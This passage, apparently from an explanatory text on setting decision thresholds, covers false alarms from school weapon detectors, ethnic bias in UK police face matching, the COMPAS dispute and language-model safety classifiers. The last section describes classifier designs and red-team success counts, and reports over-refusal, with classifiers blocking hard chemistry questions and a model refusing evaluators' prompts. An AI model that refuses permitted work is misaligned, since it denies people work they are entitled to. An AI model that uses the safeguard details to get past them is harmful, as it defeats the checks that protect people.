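The principal had not realised that the reviewers had cancelled the alert. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the video to see Allen's hand, which could make it easy to miss the later text cancelling the alert. The inspector general also found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the packet itself. A company spokesperson instead blamed the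 lighting on the packet and other problems with the image.

The software made a false positive, the reviewers corrected it within two minutes, and the school called the police anyway. School officials said that Omnilert had worked as intended, which makes sense if the software is only meant to choose images for people to check. Omnilert has sent the district's staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. A school might be willing to check 100 images to find one real danger, but much less willing to send armed officers to 100 students.

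The inspector general mostly recommended changes to how people handle alerts, which would not alter the software's threshold. The inspector general said the district should reconsider how many people receive alerts (15 did in this case), have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather asked whether racial bias had played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software looks at moving objects and does not consider race or gender. This doesn't settle the question, because software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others. Checking for that would require comparing error rates across groups. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, a question no test of the software could answer.

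### Evolv's sensitivity settings

Evolv makes walk-through scanners that use electromagnetic fields to look for concealed weapons. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, accused it of deceptively advertising that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items.

Customers can make the scanners more sensitive, which has the same effect as lowering a threshold. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarised the FTC's evidence. At average settings, the scanners allegedly failed to detect guns and knives reliably. Higher settings improved detection but raised the false positive rate to as much as 50 percent.

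In one of the FTC's examples, a student in Utica, New York, stabbed a classmate in October 2022 with a seven-inch knife that the scanners had missed. The FTC says school officials then raised the scanners' sensitivity, which led to a false alarm rate of 50 percent, double the previous rate according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*.

The Intercept (2023) gave a different order of events. It reported that the scanner had twice missed a law enforcement officer's revolver earlier that month, and the school was then told to use the highest sensitivity. The scanner then flagged a seven-year-old's lunch box as a bomb, but missed the knife on Halloween. Both accounts could be true if officials changed the settings more than once. If the scanner was already at its most sensitive when it missed the knife, no setting would have caught it, and the school needed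 a different detector.

At a false positive rate of 50 percent, guards in a school of 1,000 students would have to stop about 500 students every morning. At 30 seconds each, that is more than four hours of work. Even a low false positive rate can leave most alarms false, as with Finley's tornado warnings. In a New York subway trial, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Evolv's scanners produced 118 false positives in 2,749 scans and found 12 knives and no guns. Only 4 percent of the scans produced a false alarm, but 91 percent of the alarms were false.

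Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023 to detect more knives. The company warned customers that the scanners would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that schools might need more staff. It also advised them to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items. The Granite School District in Utah makes students send their Chromebooks through a conveyor for this reason. The district told KSL that it pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for security staff to run the scanners, so each year the staff cost more than three times as much as the machines.

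Every weapons scanner has this trade-off, so having one was not deceptive. The FTC objected that Evolv had advertised the benefits of high and low sensitivity together. Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The settlement barred it from making unsupported claims about detection and false alarms, and let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv's interim chief executive said the agency had not challenged the technology's "fundamental effectiveness".

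### How the response changes the right threshold

A false alarm from an Evolv scanner usually leads to a bag search, while the false alarm at Kenwood led to officers pointing guns at a student. The harm from a false positive depends on what people do next, so the same score can justify one response and not another. Suppose missing a gun causes 10,000 units of harm and correct decisions cause none. The threshold formula then gives a different result for each response (all the harm values are invented).

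| Response to an alert | Cost of a false alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A staff member checks the image | 1 | 0.01% |
| A guard searches a bag | 10 | 0.1% |
| The school locks its doors | 200 | 2% |
| Armed police confront the student | 1,000 | 9.1% |

If errors are weighted this way, a 1 percent chance of a gun is enough for a bag search but not for a lockdown or an armed confrontation. A low threshold is sensible if an alert only leads someone to look at a picture. It becomes dangerous if the same alert can reach the police without a reviewer's approval, as it did at Kenwood. The principal's call turned an alert that needed checking into a report of an armed person. EFF warns that telling officers to expect someone armed can get an unarmed person injured or killed.

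Police can also respond to alerts in different ways. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another false alert from Omnilert sent officers to Parkville High School in the same county. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reported that students moved elsewhere while police searched the school, before normal activities resumed. The search disrupted a Friday evening but was probably much less frightening than being handcuffed at gunpoint.

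The response also affects the cost of a miss, because missing a gun matters only to the extent that detecting it would have helped. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's call. At Antioch, the shooter fired all ten shots within 17 seconds, so officers who needed six minutes would have come too late for anyone in the cafeteria. If slow arrival halves the benefit of calling the police, the cost of a miss in the table falls to 5,000 and the threshold for an armed response rises from 9.1 to 16.7 percent.

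Schools can make detection more useful by responding faster. Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) describes a system that can automatically lock doors, send alerts and notify the police once it has verified a gun. Omnilert's chief executive argued that this automated response determines whether people live or die. But a faster response leaves less time to catch mistakes, such as a phone that looks like a pistol in a blurry picture. ZeroEyes, a competitor, has staff check images in a remote centre before the police receive an alert, and Undark reports that the whole process supposedly takes less than five seconds.

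Adding a reviewer lets the software use a low threshold while keeping a stricter standard for calling the police. This works only if reviewers pay attention and a cancelled alert stops the response. A low threshold can weaken reviewers' attention by showing them many false alarms. The NTSB called the Tempe operator's distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a system that usually needs no help. A reviewer who has dismissed hundreds of harmless images may be quicker to dismiss an image of a real gun, although nobody has reported this happening in Baltimore County.

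A false alarm can do harm even if the police don't come. Clarence Okoh, a civil rights lawyer whom Undark interviewed, pointed out that an alert gives school officials and police a legal reason to search a student. Lowering the threshold therefore exposes more students to searches. Hannah Quay-de la Vallee of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital rights group, added that students feel watched and that the money could have paid for more effective safety measures.

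Schools have little evidence for weighing these harms against the benefits. Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed studies of how well commercial AI weapons detectors work in schools or elsewhere. Even good error rates would not be enough to choose a threshold, because the choice also depends on how a school will respond to an alarm. When a metal detector goes off, a second check usually follows. Juan Gilbert, a computer scientist at the University of Florida, said he had "no idea" what the equivalent procedure was for a false positive from an AI detector.

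## Police face matching and the unequal spread of errors

When software matches a face, British police officers are supposed to compare the photographs themselves and look for other evidence before they approach anyone. If they do, a false match ought to do much less harm than the alert at Kenwood did. But a threshold that looks acceptable from the total counts of misses and false alarms can be much worse for some groups than for others. In a government-commissioned test of the police software, nearly all the false matches at one setting came from searches for Black and Asian people.

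### How a search works

UK police forces share the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs, according to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Officers use it to put a name to an unknown face in an existing picture, a practice known as retrospective facial recognition. (Live facial recognition, which scans people as they walk past a camera, is a separate system.)

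An officer starts with a probe image, such as a frame from a security camera. The software compares the face with the photographs in the database, called reference images, and gives each pair a similarity score. It discards every photograph that scores below the threshold, sorts the rest by score and returns the highest-scoring ones as a candidate list. Typically more than one officer then looks at the list, for example a facial recognition specialist and the investigating officer.

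A search can go wrong in two main ways. If the person in the probe image has a photograph in the database, the software may leave it off the list, which is a miss. If the person has no photograph there, the software may list someone else who does, which is a false match. A false match puts that stranger at risk rather than the suspect, even though the stranger may never have been near the scene.

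### What a lower threshold gains and costs

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the database's software for the Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, and described the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The researchers photographed 401 people, who were extras from acting agencies and young police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 reference images, mostly real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police. The person had a photograph in the database in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914.

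With no threshold, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a threshold lets the software return no one, and without it, a search for someone who isn't in the database still returns a list of people, all of them wrong.

| Threshold | Correct matches | False matches | Extra false matches per extra correct match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | |
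| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 21 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 65 |

The first rate is a share of the searches with a true match, and the second is a share of the searches without one. The last column compares each threshold with the one above it, on the assumption that half of searches have a true match. In 2,000 such searches, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 adds 16 correct matches and 25 false ones, or about 1.6 false matches for each correct one. Lowering it again to 0.75 adds 5 correct matches and 104 false ones.

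As with thresholds A and B, each choice here implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false match. Police who prefer 0.80 to both of its neighbours are acting as if a miss were between 1.6 and 21 times as bad as a false match. To prefer 0.90 to 0.85, they would have to think a false match at least 27 times as bad as a miss. The ratio for the last step is rough because it depends on about ten extra correct matches.

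These ratios cannot be applied directly to police work because the share of searches with a match in the database is unknown. If it were one in ten, every ratio would be nine times as high, and lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 would add about 14 false matches for each correct one.

A larger database also raises the false match rate, because every extra photograph is another chance to find a lookalike. The national database is about 100 times as large as the one in the test. If each additional block of 180,000 photographs carried the same independent risk, a false match rate of 0.2 percent would grow to about 19 percent. The risks are not independent, since some faces resemble many others and some resemble few, so this figure only illustrates how quickly the rate could rise.

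The test images were also better than many that police have to use. Most subjects faced the camera, and the researchers retook blurred shots. The National Physical Laboratory notes that poorer images can change the range of scores, so police may need a different threshold for them.

### Error rates by ethnicity and sex

At a threshold of 0.80, the average false match rate of 2.7 percent is not close to the rate for any of the main groups in the test.

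| People searched for | False matches at 0.80 | Correct matches at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |

The false match rate at 0.80 also varied by age. It was 5.2 percent for people in their twenties and 0.1 percent for those aged 42 or over.

At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it correctly matched Asian people more often than white people, and white people more often than Black people. A strict threshold therefore removes the inequality in false matches but leaves one in misses. These two inequalities affect different people. A miss may leave a crime unsolved, which harms the victim but helps a guilty suspect.

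The kinds of errors also differ between groups, so the groups can't be put in a single order from best to worst served. Asian people had both more correct matches and more false ones than white people, which would happen if all their scores ran a little high. For Black men, correct matches seem to score low, so a strict threshold misses many of these matches. For Black women, the main problem is that photographs of different women score too high.

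As a result, the same score is stronger evidence for some groups than for others. Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 raised correct matches for Black women by 1.4 percentage points and false matches by 8.7 points. For white women, it raised correct matches by 1.8 points and false matches by 0.1. If half of the searches in each group have a true match, a result that appears only when the threshold drops to 0.80 is right about one time in seven for Black women and 19 times in 20 for white women. Police who used 0.80 for everyone would be accepting far more extra false matches per extra correct one for Black women than for white women, perhaps without intending to.

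These figures come from small groups. The test included 60 Black women, and the standard error on their 9.9 percent rate is 2.6 points. The standard error on the white rate of 0.04 percent is as large as the rate itself, so the exact ratio between the groups is unreliable. The difference between the groups is still statistically significant.

Ratios can also mislead because they can fall while error rates rise for both groups. At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people, and the gap was about 5 percentage points. At 0.70, the rates were 51.0 percent for Black people and 11.6 percent for white people, so the ratio was only about 4 but the gap was 39 points. Someone who judged fairness by the ratio alone would prefer 0.70, even though both groups are much worse off there.

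The National Physical Laboratory also found that the people wrongly returned by a search usually came from the same demographic group as the person in the probe image, so who is wrongly returned depends heavily on whom the police search for. The laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrests in England and Wales, where Black women made up about 1 percent of the arrests counted and white men 69 percent. With no threshold, Black women were 4 percent of the wrong top candidates and white men were 47 percent. At a threshold of 0.70, the share of Black women rose to 9 percent and that of white men fell to 29 percent.

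But the number of wrong results also fell, because at 0.70 only 13 percent of these searches returned anyone. In 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the database, the threshold cuts the number of Black women wrongly ranked first from about 40 to 12, and the number of white men from about 470 to 38. Each group is better off with the threshold, although Black women's share of the errors rises. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can affect fairness more than bias in the software does.

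The police choose whose faces to check. For example, Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) cites South Wales figures on a related practice, in which officers check the face of somebody in front of them. In 2025, people from ethnic minorities were 24 percent of those selected for these checks, but about 7 percent of the population. The figures don't show why officers selected them, but an algorithm equally accurate for every group would still have made more errors about them than their share of the population would suggest.

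### The month of the higher threshold

Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year before the laboratory's results became public, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces. The chiefs learned in September 2024 that an earlier review by the same laboratory had found the software more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under.

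The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Police forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave them little of use, and the increase was reversed by the following month.

In returning to the old threshold, people seem to have weighed the two errors and decided that misses were worse. We cannot tell how much worse, because the complaint was about the number of possible matches, not the number of correct ones. The higher threshold removed the results of 42 searches in every 100. Suppose each of those searches had produced either the right person or only wrong ones. If 21 had found the right person, going back to the old threshold implies only that people treated a miss as at least as bad as a false match. If only 2 had, it implies that they treated a miss as at least 20 times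 as bad.

The number of leads is a bad measure on its own because, like accuracy in the camera example, it is highest at an extreme threshold. A threshold of zero would produce a lead in practically every search. Before giving up the higher threshold, the police could have followed up a sample of the results it had excluded to see how many were right. The published extracts from the documents mention no such check.

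Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. This is a little unfair to the forces, because some of the lost leads were presumably correct and the victims of those crimes also have an interest in the threshold. But the people who would be subject to the extra false matches had no say in the threshold, and most could not have known there was anything to object to.

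The privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, hadn't known about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had heard about it only the week before. She called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

When the Home Office published the test results in December 2025, it said that the software was more likely to wrongly match people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Those circumstances depend largely on the threshold. At 0.90 the test found no false matches, while at 0.75 it found them in 38.5 percent of searches for Black women who weren't in the database. Neither the department nor the police chiefs would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, so outsiders can't know which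 of these results applies.

### Human review and the inspectorate's findings

Officials defend the software by saying that it only suggests matches, which trained officers carefully review. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* says the police are confident that their training and procedures protect the public from the bias. A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the department had bought a replacement algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

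As with the school alerts, the right threshold depends on what people do with a match. A fairly low threshold is reasonable if officers reliably reject wrong candidates. The laboratory's test can't show whether they do, because it covered only the software.

Reviewers may not catch most mistakes. The software picks out the closest lookalikes among millions of photographs, and an officer then has to compare one of them with what may be a blurred frame from a shop camera.

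In the same summary, the Home Office said it had asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to look into the matter. The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, reports that UK police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74 percent returned at least one possible match. This percentage may not be comparable with the 56 and 14 percent from 2024, but it doesn't suggest that the police had gone back to a strict threshold.

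Inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence (a lead to look into), not evidence. Bot Mutiny, drawing on the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectors as finding that some "didn't always carry out enough corroborative enquiries" before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

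This weakens, but does not refute, the official defence that human checks make the software's bias harmless. Most investigators may well review matches properly, and the inspectors described the worst cases as few. But the bias is harmless only if the checks work nearly every time. Even if officers treat everyone alike, failed checks more often harm the groups that the software wrongly lists more often.

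Other findings were that some users uploaded blurred probe images or images with several faces, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. The people in those photographs could still appear on a candidate list, a risk that the rules were meant to end.

No one knows how many innocent people have suffered from a false match. According to the police chiefs' documents, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a search of the national database by November 2025. This is less reassuring because forces' records are incomplete. The inspectors found that police did not always log their searches, according to CaraComp, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why. Computer Weekly's *Scottish police hold almost no data on facial recognition use* reported that Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, said it was impossible to assess the reliability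 or fairness of the national force's searches because the force did no audits.

False matches can also harm people who are not arrested. Wilding and Boffey describe the case of Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner whom the Metropolitan Police's live cameras wrongly identified. Officers didn't arrest him, so a count of wrongful arrests would leave him out, but he says they held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

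The inspectors said that no comprehensive law governed the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced the government's plans for one in the same month.

### Unequal base rates and the COMPAS dispute

The differences in the laboratory's test arise because the software tells faces apart better in some groups than in others, or because its scores run higher for some groups. A common explanation is that developers trained the software on too few faces from some groups, although the test didn't investigate causes. Base rates cannot explain the differences, because the researchers calculated the false match rate only from searches without a true match and the correct match rate only from searches with one. Changing the number of searches of each kind would therefore not change either rate.

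In other systems, one threshold can produce unequal error rates even though the scores mean the same thing for every group. The best-known example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to commit another crime. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had received a medium or high risk score. Among those who did reoffend, 48 percent of white defendants and 28 percent of Black defendants had received a low score.

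Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the scores were equally trustworthy for Black and white defendants. Among those with medium or high scores, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. A judge could draw roughly the same conclusion from such a score whatever the defendant's race.

Both sides had their figures right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), using an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classifier:

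FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

FPR is the false positive rate, TPR is the true positive rate, p is the base rate, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct. The identity follows from counting flags in a group of N people. The classifier correctly flags p × TPR × N of them, and for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p) × N people who should not be flagged gives the false positive rate.

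If two groups have different base rates, they can't have the same values for all three of the other quantities, except in special cases such as a classifier that never raises a false alarm. An invented example has 1,000 people in each group:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
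| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The classifier flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. But people in Group 1 who would not have reoffended are four times as likely to be flagged as such people in Group 2. A developer could lower Group 1's false positive rate to 5 percent by raising the threshold for that group, but the classifier would then miss more of the group's reoffenders, and its flags would no longer be equally reliable in the two groups.

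In Broward County, about 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended by ProPublica's measure. Given those base rates and Northpointe's roughly equal predictive values, the identity implies that false positive rates could be close to equal only if the tool caught a much smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. Better calculations could not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which kind of equality matters.

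The threshold formula can't determine whether two groups should have the same threshold or the same false positive rate, but it shows what each choice involves. If scores are calibrated within each group and a wrongful flag is equally bad for everyone, the formula gives both groups the same threshold, and their false positive rates come out unequal. Equalising those rates requires a different cost ratio for each group. Someone might defend this by arguing that further mistakes do more harm to a community already harmed by excessive policing. Others would say that it holds defendants to different standards because of their race.

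The base rates are open to question because ProPublica could count only the offences that the police knew about. If officers patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, more offences there will lead to an arrest, and the difference in base rates will partly reflect the patrols. As with the tumour slides, even perfect calibration only means that the scores match the recorded labels.

Separate thresholds for each group would have a different effect in police face matching than in COMPAS. A medium or high COMPAS score was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants, so separate thresholds would have meant different standards of evidence. A face match just above 0.80 is far less reliable for a Black woman than for a white woman, so a single threshold already results in different standards, and separate thresholds could bring them closer together.

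### Three ways to reduce the inequality

The police could raise the threshold for everyone, set a different threshold for each group, or replace the software. The laboratory's figures indicate roughly what the first two options would do. Each cell of the table gives the rate of correct matches, then the rate of false matches.

| People searched for | 0.80 for all | 0.85 for all | 0.90 for all | Separate thresholds |
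|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 98.7% / 0.04% | 96.9% / 0.0% | 91.3% / 0.0% | 98.7% / 0.04% (at 0.80) |
| Asian | 99.4% / 4.0% | 99.2% / 0.2% | 97.9% / 0.0% | 99.2% / 0.2% (at 0.85) |
| Black women | 99.4% / 9.9% | 98.0% / 1.2% | 90.1% / 0.0% | 98.0% / 1.2% (at 0.85) |
| Black men | 98.9% / 0.4% | 95.3% / 0.0% | 83.0% / 0.0% | 98.9% / 0.4% (at 0.80) |

Raising the threshold for everyone is simple and applies the same rule to people of every race. In the test, raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than nine in ten false matches and lost fewer than 2 percent of the correct ones. The police had much worse results in 2024. Their images are poorer than the laboratory's, so many correct matches probably score low and are lost along with the false ones. A threshold of 0.90 would also miss Black men 17 percent of the time, compared with only 1 percent for Asian men.

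In the table, separate thresholds keep nearly all the correct matches that a threshold of 0.80 finds and avoid most of its false ones. The table somewhat overstates their performance, because each threshold was chosen and scored on the same searches. In practice, an officer would have to decide the ethnicity and sex of an unknown person from a poor photograph before running the search, and a wrong guess would apply the wrong threshold. Some people do not fit the categories, and the table has no row for the 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity in the test. A force that openly used race to decide how readily it suspects people would also face legal challenges, even if it did so to make wrongful suspicion more equal.

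Developers may be able to get some of the benefit without using racial categories. The software could measure how strongly a probe image resembles strangers in general, and require a higher match score when it resembles many of them. This would raise the threshold for any face that the software often confuses with others.

A better model is the most attractive remedy because, like the retrained camera system, it could reduce both kinds of error at once. After a software update in 2021, Home Office tests found seven times as many correct matches, according to Wilding and Boffey, though women still had more false matches than men.

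The claim that the replacement has no statistically significant bias needs some care, because significance depends on the number of people in the test and on the threshold. At 0.85, the current software had a false match rate of 1.2 percent for Black women and none for white women, and the National Physical Laboratory judged the differences between groups at that setting too small to be significant. A test of a few hundred people can therefore miss a difference that would affect many more people over hundreds of thousands of searches.

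Even the best systems have not eliminated such differences. CaraComp cites the Federation of American Scientists as reporting that the top-performing system in March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. If the men's rate were one in a million, the women's would be about one in 2,800. That rate may matter little in a single comparison, but it would produce many false matches across millions of photographs.

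Like users of a new MegaDetector version, the police will have to choose a new threshold when they change software. If the new model is better, they could get the same number of correct matches with far fewer false ones, or accept the same number of false matches and get more leads. The forces that complained in 2024 would presumably prefer more leads.

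## Deciding whether a request to a language model is harmful

Police officers can reject a false match before they act on it, but companies that run language models handle too many requests for people to check each one, so the software's decision usually takes effect at once. If the software wrongly blocks a question about a vaccine, the user gets a refusal or a weaker answer. If it wrongly lets a question through, the company may never learn what the user did with the answer.

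A "harmful request" is also harder to define than a "person" or "gun", because the same words can come from a student, a drug researcher or somebody planning an attack. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic calls such work dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can help or harm.

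### The layers that can stop a request

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a single published refusal rate can combine the effects of an input classifier, the model's own refusals, and an output filter. Some companies also reroute flagged requests to a weaker model.

| Layer | What it examines | Numerical threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The user's request | Yes |
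| Output classifier | The model's answer | Yes |
| Trained refusal | The conversation, as the model answers it | No |
| Rerouting | Nothing itself, since it acts on a classifier's flag | Only the classifier's |

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about which content to block or allow, and the developers use it to produce training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that reads each answer together with the question while the model is still writing. First, a probe, which is a formula that takes little compute, calculates a score from the numbers inside the main model as it works. If that score is high enough, a separate language model also scores the conversation, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block it.

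In an earlier two-stage version, the developers set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks and the second to flag only 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little computing time, while one at the second stage cuts off somebody's answer. The second threshold follows the approach of Neyman and Pearson, so the relative weight it implies for false alarms and missed harmful requests depends on how common harmful requests are.

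Cunningham and colleagues also build a weighting into the training, penalising the probe heavily for confident false alarms because a single flag blocks the rest of the answer. They average its scores over 16 consecutive word fragments so that one alarming word doesn't trigger a block. This resembles a rule that a pedestrian must appear in several frames before a car reacts.

When a model learns through training which requests to refuse, there is no threshold that anyone can look up. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes training in which the reward for each answer to a harmless prompt is the average of two scores, one for being helpful and one for not refusing. Weighting the scores equally is a choice, even though it looks neutral. If one score varies more than the other, it will have more influence on what the model learns.

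Developers can also weigh errors without numbers, by writing rules. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1 allow users to look for security flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, the form in which software usually reaches its users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. The company admits that some people have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program, but the rule blocks them too. It therefore rests on a judgment about how many such people there are and how much their work matters compared with the harm an attack would do.

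### One harmful request in 10,000

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95 percent of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of harmless ones. These figures are invented. In a million requests, the results would be:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Blocked | 95 | about 5,000 |
| Answered | 5 | about 994,900 |

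The classifier classifies 99.5 percent of all requests correctly, but more than 98 percent of the requests it blocks are harmless. It wrongly blocks about 53 requests for each harmful one it catches, so using it is better than having no classifier if answering a harmful request is more than about 53 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

Preventing a biological attack may justify many wrongful blocks, but the classifier may not need to be so strict. If a higher threshold would catch 90 of the harmful requests with 1,000 wrongful blocks, and the lower threshold catches five more with another 4,000, then each additional catch comes with 800 wrongful blocks. Someone could think the classifier well worth having and still set the threshold higher because 800 is too many.

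The harm from answering a request also depends on how likely the answer is to cause an attack. Most people who ask for something dangerous will never carry out an attack, and some could find the same information in a library. Suppose an attack would kill 1,000 people, and one in 100,000 harmful requests would lead to an attack if answered. The classifier then makes about 5,300 wrongful blocks for each death it prevents. If each block wastes ten minutes, people lose a total of 37 days per death prevented, which almost anyone would accept. If only one harmful request in 100 million would lead to an attack, they lose about 100 years per death prevented, and the case for blocking is much weaker.

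Nobody has measured this probability, and past attacks are weak evidence of what people could do with a new model, so even people who agree about the value of a life can disagree widely. The risk of a rare catastrophe justifies wrongly blocking many requests if the model gives an attacker substantial help that isn't available elsewhere and if blocking would stop the attacker. Anthropic claims that Fable 5 meets the first condition. Its tests showed that the model could give malicious users capabilities they "could not find anywhere else".

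A block can also do far more harm than wasting ten minutes of a user's time. A biologist who loses access for months may develop a treatment later than planned, which would harm patients. Anthropic thinks AI's greatest opportunity to do good is in biology and medicine. A classifier that blocks most biology could therefore cause deaths as well as prevent them, though deaths from a delayed drug would be much harder to trace to a blocked request than deaths from an attack would be to an allowed one.

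### Anthropic's measured error rates

An average refusal rate doesn't show which users are refused most often. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's earlier classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26 percent of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes while resisting attacks equally well, so some of the problem was a lack of ability, which better models can fix without letting more harmful requests through. Until then, a chemist could find the system close to useless while most users never notice a problem.

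Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. Paid testers tried to get each one to give detailed answers to eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The last column shows the number of attacks that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

| Design | Real traffic refused | Serious failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
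| Question and answer read together | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Two stages with a probe | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The newer designs seem to be better in both respects. Testers found eight serious failures in the three newer designs, whereas at the last generation's failure rate they would have found about 19 in the same number of attempts. The comparison isn't exact, because the questions and the payments changed between rounds. The improvement resembles that of the retrained camera system.

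The choice between the last two rows is less clear. Adding the probe raised refusals by 140 per million requests, and there is only weak evidence that it reduced failures. Testers found one failure in 198,000 attempts, when they would have expected about 1.7 if the failure rate had stayed the same. The probe's clearer advantage is that it cut the computation needed by a factor of eight.

Cunningham and colleagues also compare their final refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent that an earlier paper reported for the original system. In the table, the last-generation design had a refusal rate of 0.073 percent when they tested it with their own thresholds, so the new design seems to explain only part of that difference.

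These refusal rates are not strictly false positive rates, because some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, but the two are nearly the same when harmful requests are very rare. The failure counts are further from being a miss rate, because they measure how often determined testers succeeded rather than how many ordinary harmful requests got through.

### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

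Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had much broader safeguards, with classifiers that covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into competing models. When a classifier flagged a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the system notified the user. Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards cautiously and that they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

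This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05 percent above, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's classifiers covered most of biology, whereas the earlier ones targeted requests for help with weapons. An average over all sessions is also of little use to a biologist, whose questions would trigger the classifiers far more often than most people's. The safeguards also hindered professional testers. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

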